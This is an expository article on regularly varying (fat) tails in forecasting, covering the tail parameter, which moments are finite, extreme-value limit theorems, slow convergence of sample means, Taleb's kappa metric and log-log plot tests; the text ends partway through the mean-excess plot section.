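# Regularly varying tails and the tail parameter in forecasting heavy-tailed quantities

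## What a regularly varying tail is

Some quantities, such as hurricane damage, the loss on a bank's worst trade or the deaths in an epidemic, cannot fall below zero but have no obvious upper limit. They are hard to forecast because a few very large values can outweigh all the rest. Probability theory describes the tail, or upper end, of such a quantity by how quickly the chance of exceeding a level shrinks as the level rises. In a regularly varying tail, this chance shrinks roughly like a power of the level, and the exponent of that power, the tail parameter, measures how fat the tail is. Mathematicians developed the theory from 1930 onwards without risk in mind, and statisticians working on floods, insurance claims and market crashes took it up decades later.

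Cooke and Nieboer (2011), in *Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, introduce the subject by comparing people's heights with the cost of hurricanes. If the tallest person someone has ever met is two metres tall, they may one day meet someone taller, but they don't expect that person to be four metres tall. The record cost of a hurricane striking the United States, however, more than doubled in 2005, from $41.5 billion for Andrew (in 2011 dollars) to $91 billion for Katrina.

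### Slow and regular variation

The survival function S(x) is the probability that the quantity X exceeds x. A regularly varying tail is defined by how S(x) falls towards zero as x grows. The simplest fat tail is an exact power, S(x) = x^(-α) for x above 1. Real quantities seldom follow an exact power over their whole range, so the definition allows a correction factor that changes too slowly to alter the exponent α.

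A positive function L is slowly varying if, for every t above 0, L(tx)/L(x) tends to 1 as x grows. Positive constants are slowly varying. So is log x, even though it grows without bound, because log(tx)/log x = 1 + (log t)/(log x), and the last term tends to 0. The function x^0.1 also grows slowly, but it is not slowly varying, because doubling x multiplies it by 2^0.1, about 1.07, however large x is.

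A tail is regularly varying if

S(x) = L(x) x^(-α),

with L slowly varying and α above 0. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, call a variable with such a survival function fat-tailed and call α its tail parameter. The smaller α is, the fatter the tail; α also settles which averages are finite.

Dividing S(tx) by S(x) turns the definition into a rule about scale:

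S(tx)/S(x) = [L(tx)/L(x)] t^(-α) → t^(-α).

For t above 1, the left-hand side is the probability that an event larger than x is also larger than tx. At α = 2 and for large x, doubling the size quarters the probability, and multiplying the size by ten divides the probability by a hundred. At α = 1, doubling the size halves the probability, and at α = 0.5 about 71 percent of it remains. These proportions hold however large x becomes. With the exponential tail S(x) = e^(-x), by contrast, doubling x from 1 to 2 leaves 37 percent of the probability, while doubling it from 10 to 20 leaves one part in 22,000.

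A regularly varying tail can approach its limiting behavior slowly. With α = 2 and L(x) = log x, doubling the threshold from 10 to 20 leaves 0.325 of the probability, compared with 0.25 in the limit. Doubling from 1,000 leaves 0.275, and doubling from a million leaves 0.263. A forecaster who measured the exponent at 10 would think the tail considerably fatter than it is. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, calls the level beyond which L is effectively constant the "Karamata point" and recommends fitting the tail only above it. Many standard families have such a point, but the logarithmic example does not, because log x grows without bound.

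The power form follows from assuming only that, as x grows, S(tx)/S(x) approaches some positive limit g(t) for every t. Scaling up by s and then by t is the same as scaling up by st, so g(st) = g(s)g(t), and for a survival function the only solutions are powers of t. The assumption means that, far enough out, the effect of a change of scale no longer depends on the starting point.

Jovan Karamata (1902–1967) introduced regular variation in 1930, for continuous functions (Bingham and Ostaszewski, *The Steinhaus Theorem and Regular Variation*). Bingham's *Regular Variation and Probability* (2007) traces parts of the idea to Edmund Landau in 1911 and George Pólya in 1917, both of whom wanted it for number theory. Karamata's school dropped the subject in 1963, and when Bingham later asked one of its members why, he was told that "they hadn't known what it was good for". G. N. Sakovich had already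 connected it with the limit theorems of probability in a 1956 paper that everyone overlooked. William Feller's 1966 textbook established the connection. The practical motivation came from a 1953 North Sea storm surge that killed 1,783 people in the Netherlands. The Dutch government made the study of such disasters a priority, and one result was Laurens de Haan's 1970 thesis on regular variation and sample extremes.

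### Which distributions qualify

For some common distributions, the table gives the probability of exceeding 2x divided by the probability of exceeding x, when x is large. Φ is the distribution function of the standard normal.

| Distribution | S(x) | Limit of S(2x)/S(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto | (θ/x)^α, for x above θ | 2^(-α) |
| Burr | (κ/(x^τ + κ))^c | 2^(-τc) |
| Fréchet | 1 − exp(−x^(-α)) | 2^(-α) |
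| Absolute Student t, α degrees of freedom | close to a constant times x^(-α) | 2^(-α) |
| Exponential | e^(-λx) | 0 |
| Stretched exponential (Weibull, τ below 1) | exp(−(x/κ)^τ) | 0 |
| Lognormal | 1 − Φ((log x − μ)/σ) | 0 |

The first four are fat-tailed and the last three are not. Student's t is a bell-shaped curve with two tails. Taleb uses it as a convenient stand-in for power laws when the data can be positive or negative. Taking absolute values folds it onto the positive axis.

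The Burr distribution is easy to check by hand. Take the factor x^τ out of the denominator, and its survival function becomes

S(x) = κ^c x^(-τc) (1 + κx^(-τ))^(-c).

The last bracket tends to 1 as x grows, so the factor multiplying x^(-τc) tends to the constant κ^c. This factor is a slowly varying L, and the tail parameter is τc. L doesn't have to tend to a constant, though. In the log-gamma distribution, which Cooke and Nieboer also list, L behaves like a power of log x.

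The lognormal takes slightly more work, and it is the case to remember, because it looks so much like a member. A quantity is lognormal when its logarithm is normal. Set μ = 0 and σ = 1, so that S(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z = log x. For large z that chance is close to e^(-z²/2)/(z√(2π)). Multiplying x by t adds log t to z, and working out the ratio gives

S(tx)/S(x) ≈ t^(-log x) e^(-(log t)²/2).

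In a regularly varying tail, the exponent of t would settle at −α. For the standard lognormal it is −log x, which keeps falling as x grows. The probability of exceeding 20 is about 1/8 of the probability of exceeding 10, but the same ratio is 1/35 for doubling from 100 and 1/167 for doubling from 1,000. A lognormal therefore resembles a power law whose α rises with x. For general μ and σ, this α is roughly (log x − μ)/σ², so it rises slowly when σ is large, which is why the two are hard to tell apart from data.

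### Where fat tails sit among heavy tails

Fat-tailed distributions are the innermost of four nested classes. *An Introduction to Heavy-Tailed and Subexponential Distributions* (Foss, Korshunov and Zachary, 2013) covers the outer three in detail.

The widest class is the heavy-tailed distributions, whose survival function S(x) can't be bounded by any decaying exponential. This means that for every λ > 0, S(x)e^(λx) is unbounded as x grows. Equivalently, the mean of e^(λX) is infinite for every λ > 0.

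Long-tailed distributions are the heavy-tailed distributions for which S(x + y)/S(x) tends to 1 as x grows, for every fixed y. If a quantity with such a distribution exceeds a very high level, it will very probably exceed that level by any given fixed amount. Every regularly varying tail has this property. For any t above 1, x + y is below tx once x is large, so S(x + y)/S(x) is at least S(tx)/S(x), which tends to t^(-α). Choosing t close enough to 1 brings this limit as close to 1 as we like.

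The subexponential class is narrower still. If X₁ and X₂ are independent draws from a distribution, the distribution is subexponential when P(X₁ + X₂ > x)/P(X₁ > x) tends to 2 as x grows. For large x, the chance that the larger draw exceeds x is also about twice the chance that a given draw does. So when the total is very large, it is nearly always because one draw was very large. Foss and colleagues call this the principle of a single big jump. They illustrate it with two draws whose total is known to be 25. If the draws come from a stretched exponential with τ = 0.5, one of them probably accounts for nearly the whole total. If they are exponential, every split is equally likely. If they come from a Weibull distribution with τ = 2, which has a light tail, splits close to half and half are the most likely.

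Fat tails are subexponential because the sum of two independent quantities with the same α has a tail close to x^(-α)(L₁(x) + L₂(x)), as Cooke and Nieboer show. This is 2S(x) when the two quantities have the same distribution. The lognormal and the stretched exponential are subexponential but not fat-tailed. The differences between the outer classes matter much less in practice, since Foss and colleagues regard heavy-tailed distributions that are not subexponential as pathological.

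Moving from the subexponential class to the fat-tailed one gives a forecaster a number, α, that ranks tails by how heavy they are in the limit. Cooke and Nieboer point out that no such index exists for the subexponential class. They also propose an "obesity index", the probability that among four independent draws the sum of the largest and smallest exceeds the sum of the middle two. On that measure a stretched exponential with τ = 1/4 is more extreme than a Pareto with α = 1, although the Pareto has an infinite mean and the stretched exponential has finite moments of every order. In a sample of ordinary size, a tail outside the fat-tailed class can therefore look more extreme than one inside it.

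### One name for two numbers

The literature uses "tail index" for both α and 1/α. Cooke and Nieboer use it for α, and so do Chen and Wang (2024) in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, where they alternate between "tail index" and "tail parameter". *Regression estimator for the tail index* (2017) uses it for ξ, the shape parameter of extreme value theory, which equals 1/α for a fat tail. Part of the confusion comes from estimation. *Once more on comparison of tail index estimators* (2011) writes the tail in terms of α but notes that most estimators of the tail index estimate 1/α.

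The ambiguity matters because a fatter tail has a smaller α but a larger ξ. A reported tail index of 0.5 could mean α = 0.5, in which case doubling x leaves 71 percent of the tail probability, or ξ = 0.5, which corresponds to α = 2 and leaves 25 percent. Some papers mix the conventions within a single passage. *Managing catastrophic changes in a collective* defines the tail index as the α in x^(-α) and then states that a greater tail index means a fatter tail, which is true of ξ but not of α. Its own estimate, α ≈ 3.7, corresponds to ξ ≈ 0.27. The safest way to tell which convention a published figure uses is to find the formula for S(x) and see where the number appears in it.

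The adjectives are also used inconsistently. Taleb and colleagues reserve "fat-tailed" for regular variation, but in his book of the same year, Taleb also applies "fat tails" to extremely thick tails outside the power-law class, and he avoids the term "heavy tails".

### The two limit theorems

Forecasts of extremes have to extrapolate beyond the data, and two theorems provide some justification for this. One concerns the largest value in a sample, and the other concerns the amounts by which observations exceed a high threshold.

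Take n independent draws from the same distribution and let M be the largest. M is at most x exactly when every draw is, so the probability is (1 − S(x))^n. For a Pareto distribution, measure the maximum in units of a = θn^(1/α). Then S(az) = z^(-α)/n, and

P(M/a ≤ z) = (1 − z^(-α)/n)^n → exp(−z^(-α)).

The limit is the Fréchet distribution, with the same α as the original draws. For a general fat tail, choosing a so that S(a) is about 1/n makes nS(az) tend to z^(-α) by the scaling rule, and the same calculation then gives the same limit. Convergence can be quick. With Pareto draws, α = 2 and n = 100, the exact chance that the maximum stays below 10θ is 0.366, and the Fréchet limit gives 0.368. The typical maximum grows in proportion to a, so a sample a hundred times larger has a typical maximum ten times larger when α = 2 and a hundred times larger when α = 1.

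Maurice Fréchet found this limit in 1927. Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett, in 1928, obtained the full family of possible limits, and Boris Gnedenko gave the conditions for the Fréchet case in 1943. If the maximum, after shifting and rescaling, has any non-trivial limit at all, its distribution function must take the form

G(x) = exp(−(1 + ξx)^(-1/ξ)), for 1 + ξx above 0,

up to location and scale, with exp(−e^(-x)) as the case ξ = 0. A positive ξ gives the Fréchet type, zero gives the Gumbel type and a negative ξ gives the Weibull type, where the quantity has an upper bound. Bingham states the condition for the Fréchet type: maxima have a Fréchet limit with parameter α if and only if the survival function is regularly varying with index −α. So anyone who assumes a Fréchet limit has already assumed a fat tail, and the reverse. Lognormal maxima have a Gumbel limit instead.

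The theorem for exceedances, which carries the names of James Pickands, Guus Balkema and Laurens de Haan, dates from the mid-1970s. Fix a threshold u, keep only the observations above it, and look at the excess y = X − u. If the excesses, suitably rescaled, have a non-trivial limit as u rises, that limit is the generalized Pareto distribution:

P(X − u > y | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(-1/ξ),

where σ is a scale that depends on u, and ξ is the same number as in the limit for maxima. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes the exponential e^(-y/σ). For a fat tail the result follows from the scaling rule in one line. The conditional probability is S(u + y)/S(u), and u + y is u multiplied by 1 + y/u, so the ratio is close to (1 + y/u)^(-α). That is the generalized Pareto formula with ξ = 1/α and σ = u/α. With α = 2 and a threshold of 100, σ is 50, and the chance that an exceedance goes past 200 is (1 + 0.5 ×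 100/50)^(-2), or one in four, as the doubling rule requires.

The generalized Pareto family in this theorem includes exponential and bounded tails as well as power laws, and only a positive ξ makes the tail fat. Evidence that a tail is fat therefore has to come from the data or from some knowledge of how the quantity arises. Neither theorem gives the level at which the approximation becomes good. That level depends on L, and *Regression estimator for the tail index* treats recovering L in real problems as unrealistic, which is why practitioners estimate ξ directly.

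### How uncertain growth makes a fat tail

One mechanism that produces fat tails needs nothing exotic. Let a quantity start at 1 and grow to X = e^r, where the growth exponent r is uncertain and has an exponential distribution with rate λ, so that P(r > y) = e^(-λy). X exceeds x exactly when r exceeds log x. Therefore

P(X > x) = e^(-λ log x) = x^(-λ), for x above 1.

This is a Pareto distribution with α = λ and L = 1. Conversely, the logarithm of such a Pareto quantity is exponential.

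Taleb and colleagues proposed this with epidemics in mind. They drew a million values of the growth r with λ = 1/2, which gives r a mean of 2, and compared them with the resulting sizes, X = e^r. The kurtosis, a measure of how far extreme values dominate a sample, was 9 for r and about a million for X, because a single observation dominated the sample of X. The formula shows how a moderate spread in growth produces an enormous spread in size. At α = 1/2, X exceeds 100 with probability 0.1, 10,000 with probability 0.01 and a million with probability 0.001, yet these levels correspond to values of r of only 4.6, 9.2 and 13.8.

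The tail gets heavier over time, at least when the uncertainty is about a persistent rate. Suppose growth continues at a constant but unknown annual rate, exponentially distributed with a mean of 10 percent (λ = 10). After T years the growth exponent is T times that rate, so α is 10/T, which is 2 after five years and 1 after ten. If each year's growth is instead an independent draw from the same distribution, the total has a gamma distribution, X is log-gamma, and α stays at 10. The tail gets heavier in the first case because any error about the rate goes in the same direction every year.

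The argument depends on the shape of r's own tail. Cooke and Nieboer give the general condition, which is that e^r has a fat tail with parameter α when P(r > y + s)/P(r > y) tends to e^(-αs) as y grows, for every s. Exponential and gamma growth meet this condition, but normal growth does not, because a normal tail falls faster than any exponential. X is then lognormal. Taleb and colleagues also claim, more loosely, that errors in growth rates make the tail fatter. With normal errors, a larger variance does raise the chance of very large outcomes, but it never yields a finite α. A forecaster who models the growth exponent as normal therefore rules out a fat tail in X before looking at any data on X.

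## What the tail parameter decides about averages

A forecast of next year's hurricane damage is usually a forecast of its average, and for some fat tails the average is infinite. The tail parameter α determines whether the mean and other moments are finite. The p-th moment of X is the average of X^p, so the first moment is the mean, and the variance is finite when the second moment is. When the mean is finite, α also determines how fast the average of a sample approaches it, which can matter just as much to a forecaster with a few hundred observations.

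### Which moments are finite

X^p is the integral of px^(p-1) from 0 up to X. A level x contributes to this integral only if X exceeds it, which happens with probability S(x). Averaging over all the values X can take therefore gives

E[X^p] = p ∫ x^(p-1) S(x) dx, with x running from 0 to infinity.

For a fat tail, x^(p-1)S(x) equals L(x)x^(p-1-α). Without L, the integral out to infinity is finite if p is below α, which puts the exponent below −1, and infinite if p is above α. Putting L back doesn't change either result, because a slowly varying function eventually lies between x^(-ε) and x^ε for any ε > 0. So the p-th moment is finite for p below α and infinite for p above α. *Regularly varying non-stationary Galton–Watson processes with immigration* (2018) gives the theorem in this form, which leaves the case p = α open.

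When p equals α, the p-th moment is finite only if the integral of L(x)/x converges. If L is constant, the integral grows like log x and the moment is infinite. If L(x) = 1/log²x, the integral from a to infinity is 1/log a, and the moment is finite. Taleb and colleagues write that the p-th moment is finite if and only if α is greater than p, and Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020) repeat this in *Forecasting*, a long survey of forecasting methods. The moment is indeed finite whenever α is greater than p, but the second example shows that it can also be finite when α equals p. The "if and only if" statement does hold for the exact Pareto, where L is constant, and Chen and Wang state it for that case.

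One example of the failure is S(x) = e/(x log²x) for x above e, where α is 1 but the mean is finite and equals 2e, about 5.4. This mean would be very hard to learn from data, because nearly 4 percent of it comes from values above a million, which turn up about once in 70 million draws. The correction is needed to state the theorem correctly, but it hardly matters in practice, since no sample could establish that α is exactly 1 with this particular L.

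### What six values of α imply

The table applies the theorem to an exact Pareto tail. The 1-in-100 level is the level that a single draw exceeds with probability 0.01.

| α | Mean | Variance | Fourth moment | Mean of the values above u | 1-in-1,000 level divided by 1-in-100 level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | finite | finite | infinite | 1.5u | 2.2 |
| 2 | finite | infinite | infinite | 2u | 3.2 |
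| 1.5 | finite | infinite | infinite | 3u | 4.6 |
| 1.13 | finite | infinite | infinite | 8.7u | 7.7 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | infinite | infinite | 10 |
| 0.62 | infinite | infinite | infinite | infinite | 41 |

The fifth column comes from the same kind of integral as the moments. Given that X exceeds u, its mean is u plus the average excess:

E[X | X > u] = u + (1/S(u)) ∫ S(x) dx, with x running from u to infinity.

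For α above 1, Karamata's theorem says that this integral is close to uS(u)/(α − 1) when u is large. (The appendix to *A unified construction for series representations and finite approximations of completely random measures* (2019) has the general version.) Substituting gives

E[X | X > u] ≈ u + u/(α − 1) = αu/(α − 1).

For the exact Pareto the formula is exact at every u above the minimum. For other fat tails it holds in the limit.

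The mean of the exceedances is therefore a fixed multiple of the threshold, however high the threshold is. In a thin-tailed normal distribution, by contrast, values above four standard deviations average only about 4.2 standard deviations. Taleb concludes that under a power law there is no typical large deviation. If α is 1.13 and a forecaster knows only that a loss exceeded $1 billion, the expected loss is $8.7 billion. Half of such losses are below $1.85 billion, because the median exceedance is 2^(1/α) times the threshold. A few enormous losses pull the mean far above the median.

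The multiple α/(α − 1) is also very sensitive to α when α is close to 1. It is 6 at α = 1.2, 11 at α = 1.1 and 21 at α = 1.05. The ratio of the two levels, shown in the last column of the table, rises only from 7.7 to 10 as α falls from 1.13 to 1, while the mean goes from finite to infinite. Two forecasters who disagree slightly about α can therefore roughly agree about the 1-in-1,000 event even though their averages differ by an arbitrarily large amount.

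### How slowly a sample mean settles

A finite mean is useful only if it can be estimated from data. A sample of n draws seldom contains a value far above the 1-in-n level, so it gives little direct information about how much values above that level contribute to the mean. For an exact Pareto with minimum 1, values above u contribute S(u)αu/(α − 1) to a mean of α/(α − 1), so their share of the mean is uS(u). At the 1-in-n level, u is n^(1/α) and S(u) is 1/n, so the share is n^(-(1-1/α)).

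At α = 1.13, values above the 1-in-1,000 level contribute 45 percent of the true mean. A sample of 1,000 has a 37 percent chance of containing no such values. The means of samples without them average only 55 percent of the true mean, and the shortfall can't be detected from the sample alone.

The ordinary central limit theorem needs a finite variance, but the variance is infinite when α is between 1 and 2. A more general version, which Taleb credits to Paul Lévy, applies instead. The spread of a sum of n draws around its expected value then grows like n^(1/α) rather than √n, up to a slowly varying factor when L is not constant. The error of the sample mean is this spread divided by n, so it shrinks like n^(-(1-1/α)). Halving the error takes 2^(α/(α-1)) times as much data.

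| α | Share of the mean from above the 1-in-1,000 level | Data to halve the error | Data to cut the error tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 4 times as much | 100 times as much |
| 1.5 | 10% | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| 1.25 | 25% | 32 times | 100,000 times |
| 1.13 | 45% | 414 times | about 490 million times |

Every α above 2 gives the familiar factor of 4 in the long run. At exactly α = 2, the spread of the sum grows like √(n log n), so the factor is slightly more than 4.

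At α = 1.13, averaging a million draws cuts the error of a single draw by a factof about 4.9, the same reduction that 24 normal draws achieve. At α = 1.01, a million draws cut it by only 13 percent. Taleb and colleagues warn that a forecaster can be as wrong with a million fat-tailed observations as with one, which is close to literally true at α = 1.01 and a slight overstatement at α = 1.13.

The same arithmetic applies to the variance. X² exceeds x when X exceeds √x, so X² has tail parameter α/2. At α = 3 the variance is finite, but X² has tail parameter 1.5, so halving the error in a sample variance takes eight times as much data. A standard error calculated from such a sample is therefore an unreliable estimate of the uncertainty in the mean.

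For an exact Pareto with α at or below 1, the sample mean does not settle on a finite value. Taleb and colleagues say that the theoretical mean "is not defined", which is true of quantities with two very fat tails, such as the Cauchy distribution. For a quantity that cannot fall below zero, the mean is infinite, and the sample mean tends to infinity as the sample grows, by a law of large numbers that Chen and Wang cite. The rate of growth depends on α. At α = 1 the typical sample mean of a Pareto grows like log n, so ten times as much data adds about 2.3 times the minimum value. At α = 0.62 it grows like n^0.61, so ten times as much data multiplies it by about 4. The average loss per event over 50 years of records would then typically be much lower than the average over 500 years, even if the process had not changed.

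### Taleb's measure of how much data is needed

These rates describe large samples, and they leave out how large the error is to begin with. Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, proposed a measure for samples of any size. Let M(n) be the mean absolute deviation of a sum of n independent draws, which is the average distance between the sum and its expected value. Unlike the standard deviation, it is finite whenever the mean is. The metric κ is the number that satisfies

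M(n)/M(1) = n^(1/(2-κ)).

For normal draws M(n) grows like √n, so κ is 0. If M(n) grew in proportion to n, κ would be 1 and averaging would not reduce the error. For the stable distributions, which are the possible limits of rescaled sums, κ is exactly 2 − α at every n. For other distributions it varies with n. For two Pareto draws with α = 3, κ is 0.465, so adding the second draw raises the mean deviation of the sum by 57 percent, compared with 41 percent for normal draws. Over 100 draws κ falls to 0.281, and it tends to 0 as n grows because the variance is finite.

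The metric κ can differ between distributions with the same α. A Student t with three degrees of freedom also has α = 3, but its κ for two draws is 0.29, because its bell-shaped middle makes the sum more stable. So α alone does not determine how well a sample of ordinary size estimates the mean.

Taleb uses κ to calculate how many draws give an average as reliable as that of n normal draws with the same M(1). His formula is n^(1/(1-κ)), by which matching 30 normal draws takes 120 draws from the Student t with α = 3, a common model of market returns, and 543 from the Pareto. These numbers are too high. The error of the average is M(n)/n, and setting the two errors equal under the definition of κ gives an exponent of (2 − κ)/(2(1 − κ)). With the same values of κ, this reduces the numbers to about 60 and 130. Even these are too high, because κ falls as the sample grows. Solving the paper's exact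 formula for M(n) in the Student case gives 44 draws instead of 120.

A much larger figure is more widely cited. Taleb and colleagues write that the sample mean of an "80/20" Pareto, with α about 1.13, needs 10^14 observations to match the mean of 30 normal ones. They cite Taleb's work, and the figure probably comes from a table in his book that lists 1.86 × 10^14 for α = 9/8. Other passages in the book put the requirement at 10^11 and at more than 10^9.

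The table entry is for a one-tailed stable distribution, not a Pareto. At α = 9/8 the error of the sample mean shrinks like n^(-1/9), so solving for n raises every other term in the calculation to the ninth power. Under the 2018 paper's convention, single draws from the stable and normal distributions have the same mean deviation, and the required n is 30^4.5, or about 4.4 million. The table instead gives both distributions the same σ, the width parameter in the formula for stable distributions, which makes the mean deviation of a single stable draw about seven times that of a normal draw. Seven to the ninth power is roughly 40 million, and multiplying this by 4.4 million gives the figure in the table to within rounding.

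The figure is just as sensitive to α. In an exact Pareto, the top fifth of draws accounts for 0.2^(1-1/α) of the total, which is 80 percent when α is log 5/log 4, or about 1.16. Repeating the table's calculation at this α gives about 3.6 × 10^10, some 5,000 times less. So 10^14 is correct under the table's assumptions, but it shouldn't be quoted as a property of 80/20 distributions. The practical conclusion still holds, because no one has even 4.4 million independent hurricanes or wars to average.

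### Computing the mean from an estimated α

Taleb recommends estimating α first and calculating the mean from it, rather than using the sample mean. He calls this a plug-in estimate. For an exact Pareto with minimum 1, the maximum-likelihood estimate of α is 1 divided by the average of log X, and the mean is α/(α − 1). Because log X is exponentially distributed, its average converges quickly. The standard error of the estimated α is about α/√n, which causes a relative error of about 1/((α − 1)√n) in the mean. Halving that error takes four times as much data at every α above 1, whereas halving the sample mean's error takes 414 times as much at α = 1.13.

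The plug-in mean is more accurate than the sample mean at the sample sizes forecasters have. With 1,000 draws at α = 1.5, the sample mean is typically wrong by about 11 percent and the plug-in mean by about 5 percent. At α = 1.13, the true mean is 8.7, and the sample mean is off by around 60 percent on average. The plug-in mean falls between about 6 and 17 in 95 percent of samples. That range is still wide, but the plug-in mean, unlike the sample mean, doesn't depend on whether one giant value happened to occur.

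The plug-in mean is less reliable in smaller samples. With 100 draws at α = 1.13, the estimate of α is 1 or below about one time in ten, which makes the plug-in mean infinite. Estimates above 1 can still be so close to 1 that the mean is very large. Among these finite means, the chance of exceeding a large value y shrinks only like 1/y, so they have a fat tail with a tail parameter of 1. Converting an interval for α into an interval for the mean is safer than giving a single number. If the interval for α includes 1, the upper end for the mean is infinite, and the forecaster should report that.

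The method's precision also depends on the assumption that the tail is Pareto. Real data seldom follow a Pareto distribution over their whole range, so in practice a forecaster would average the observations below a threshold u in the usual way and use αu/(α − 1) as the mean of those above it. If the tail is actually lognormal, that formula is wrong, and collecting more data at the same threshold does not correct the error. Taleb reproduces an application to war deaths from his work with Pasquale Cirillo, which also imposes an upper limit on the toll. The fitted means are 3.3 to 3.8 times the sample means, depending on the threshold. Higher fitted means are expected in theory because most samples miss the largest events, but the true mean of the process is unknown, so the comparison can't show that the fitted means are close to it.

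### Whether fat-tailed quantities are forecastable

Taleb and colleagues extend their argument from the slow convergence of sample means to forecasting in general. They write that variables with α at or below 1 are "simply not forecastable" and that a conservative rule is to treat those with α up to 2.5 as not forecastable in practice. In their survey, Petropoulos and colleagues repeat both thresholds and add that forecasting can take place above 2.5. The survey isn't independent support, because Cirillo wrote that part of it and also co-wrote the original paper.

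The line at 2.5 is only a rule of thumb, because the standard error of a sample mean grows gradually as α falls toward 2, where the variance becomes infinite. For a generalized Pareto quantity that starts at zero, the standard deviation is √(α/(α − 2)) times the mean, or 2.24 times at α = 2.5. A sample of 1,000 then gives the mean with a standard error of about 7 percent, compared with 3 percent for an exponential quantity. Many forecasters would be happy with 7 percent. At α = 2.1 the standard error is 14 percent.

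κ does not give a cutoff in α either. Taleb treats any κ above 0.15 as a sign that the normal approximation is highly unreliable. For 100 draws, a Pareto with α = 4 has a κ of 0.211 and fails this test, while a Student t with α = 3.25 has a κ of 0.138 and passes despite its lower α. Taleb and colleagues illustrate their argument with a lognormal, which has no finite α. About 85 percent of its observations fall below the mean, which implies a σ of about 2. All its moments are finite, but the standard error of the average of 1,000 draws is 23 percent of the true mean.

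A better argument for caution when α is near 2.5 is that the sample variance converges slowly. At α = 2.5, X² has a tail parameter of 1.25, so halving the error in the sample variance takes 32 times as much data. The forecaster's mean may be accurate to 7 percent, but the sample gives a poor estimate of that accuracy. Treating the mean as unknown is sensible with 30 or 50 observations, which is common for disasters, but excessive with 100,000 insurance claims.

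The claim about means is correct when α is below 1. Under such a model, every finite forecast of the mean is too low, and the sample mean tends to rise as data accumulate. It is a separate question whether the model can be right for a quantity with a physical upper limit, such as deaths in a pandemic.

The claim about means does not extend to forecasting in general. Petropoulos and colleagues may be right that any statistical forecasting of the mean "or another quantity" needs the law of large numbers, but the law works for many quantities other than the mean. For example, to forecast how often X will exceed a level x, a forecaster can score each observation as 1 if it exceeds x and 0 otherwise. These scores have a finite mean and variance whatever α is, and their average estimates S(x) with a standard error of √(S(x)(1 − S(x))/n).

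Quantiles inherit this. Let q be the level that a draw exceeds with probability p. Near q, raising the level by 1 percent lowers the exceedance probability by about α percent. An error in the observed proportion therefore turns into an error in the level once it is divided by αp, and the relative standard error of the sample quantile is

(1/α) √((1 − p)/(np)).

For the median, where p is one half, the relative error is 1/(α√n). At α = 0.62 the mean is infinite, but 1,000 observations locate the median to within about 5 percent. Quadrupling the data halves the error at any α. For quantiles in general, the error grows in proportion to 1/α as α falls, with no abrupt change at α = 1 or α = 2.5. Chen and Wang therefore advise using methods based on ranked observations rather than moments whenever the mean may be infinite.

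Taleb and colleagues acknowledge that survival functions can be forecast, but call such forecasts "essentially useless for risk management" because insurers pay according to the size of a loss, not a fixed sum per loss, and rely on measures such as expected shortfall, the mean loss beyond an extreme quantile. They also quote the statistician Andrew Gelman's reaction to the dispute, that "point forecasts are close to useless, and distributional forecasts are really hard". They reply that the problem is worse than that, since an empirical distribution leaves out the tail events that have not happened yet.

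This objection is strong when someone bears the whole loss without limit, but many decisions are different. The height of a dyke depends on a quantile of the water level, and the same paper praises the Dutch for building dykes to withstand extremes rather than averages. Contracts often cap the loss, and a capped loss has a finite mean at every α. For a Pareto with α = 0.62 and minimum 1, the mean of the loss capped at 1,000 is 34.7, and an estimate from 1,000 observations has a standard error of about 12 percent. Taleb similarly distinguishes a variable from a person's exposure to it, and allows risky decisions under fat tails as long as the loss is bounded.

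The number of observations beyond the level limits the accuracy of quantile forecasts. At α = 0.62 and n = 1,000, the formula gives a relative error of 5 percent for the median and 51 percent for the 1-in-100 level, which only about ten observations exceed. For the 1-in-1,000 level, with a single exceedance, the error is larger than the level itself. Beyond that point, a forecaster has to extrapolate with an estimated α, and the result depends on whether the tail is regularly varying.

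## Testing whether the tail is regularly varying

A forecaster who uses a power law to extrapolate beyond the data needs some reason to think the tail follows one. Several standard checks on the largest observations can provide evidence for this, but a lognormal with a large σ can pass most of them. For example, a lognormal with median 1 and σ = 2 is not fat-tailed and all its moments are finite, but a sample of 5,000 draws gives little sign of either fact.

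### The log-log plot

The first check requires only sorting the sample and plotting the share of observations at or above each value against that value, with both axes logarithmic. Under an exact power law, log S(x) equals a constant minus α log x, so the points lie along a straight line with slope −α.

A roughly straight line is weak evidence, as Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, demonstrate. They drew 100 values above 15 from each of three distributions: a Pareto with α = 1.5, a lognormal with σ = 2 and an exponential. All three plots look roughly straight. (Their exponents describe the density and so exceed α by 1, which makes this Pareto's exponent 2.5 in their notation.)

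Another problem is that least-squares fits of the line are biased and inaccurate, as Goldstein, Morris and Yen found in *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution*. Clauset and colleagues tried such fits on 10,000 Pareto draws with α = 1.5. Lines through two kinds of histogram gave estimates of 0.39 and 0.19. A line through the sorted data gave a close estimate, 1.487, but its actual error was more than forty times the stated standard error of 0.0003.

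A lognormal can look straight because, as explained earlier, it resembles a power law whose α rises slowly with x when σ is large. The table gives this local exponent, which is the downward slope of the log-log plot, xf(x)/S(x), where f is the density:

| | At the median | At 10 times the median | At 100 times | At 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 1 | 0.80 | 2.64 | 4.81 | 7.05 |
| σ = 2 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 1.32 | 1.85 |
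| σ = 3.6 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.64 |

At σ = 1 the plot visibly bends. At σ = 3.6 the exponent rises by only 0.15 between 100 and 1,000 times the median, a change that few samples could reveal. In the example with σ = 2, the exponent climbs from 1.32 at 100 to 1.85 at 1,000, but only about 53 of the 5,000 draws exceed 100, and only one or two exceed 1,000. Nearly all the points therefore lie near the bottom of that range, and 53 observations determine α only to within about 14 percent.

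### The mean-excess plot

A mean excess plot shows, for each observation u, the average amount by which the larger observations exceed u. If the tail is regularly varying with α above 1, this average is close to u/(α − 1) for large u, so the plot should eventually become a straight line with slope 1/(α − 1). An exponential distribution gives a flat line.

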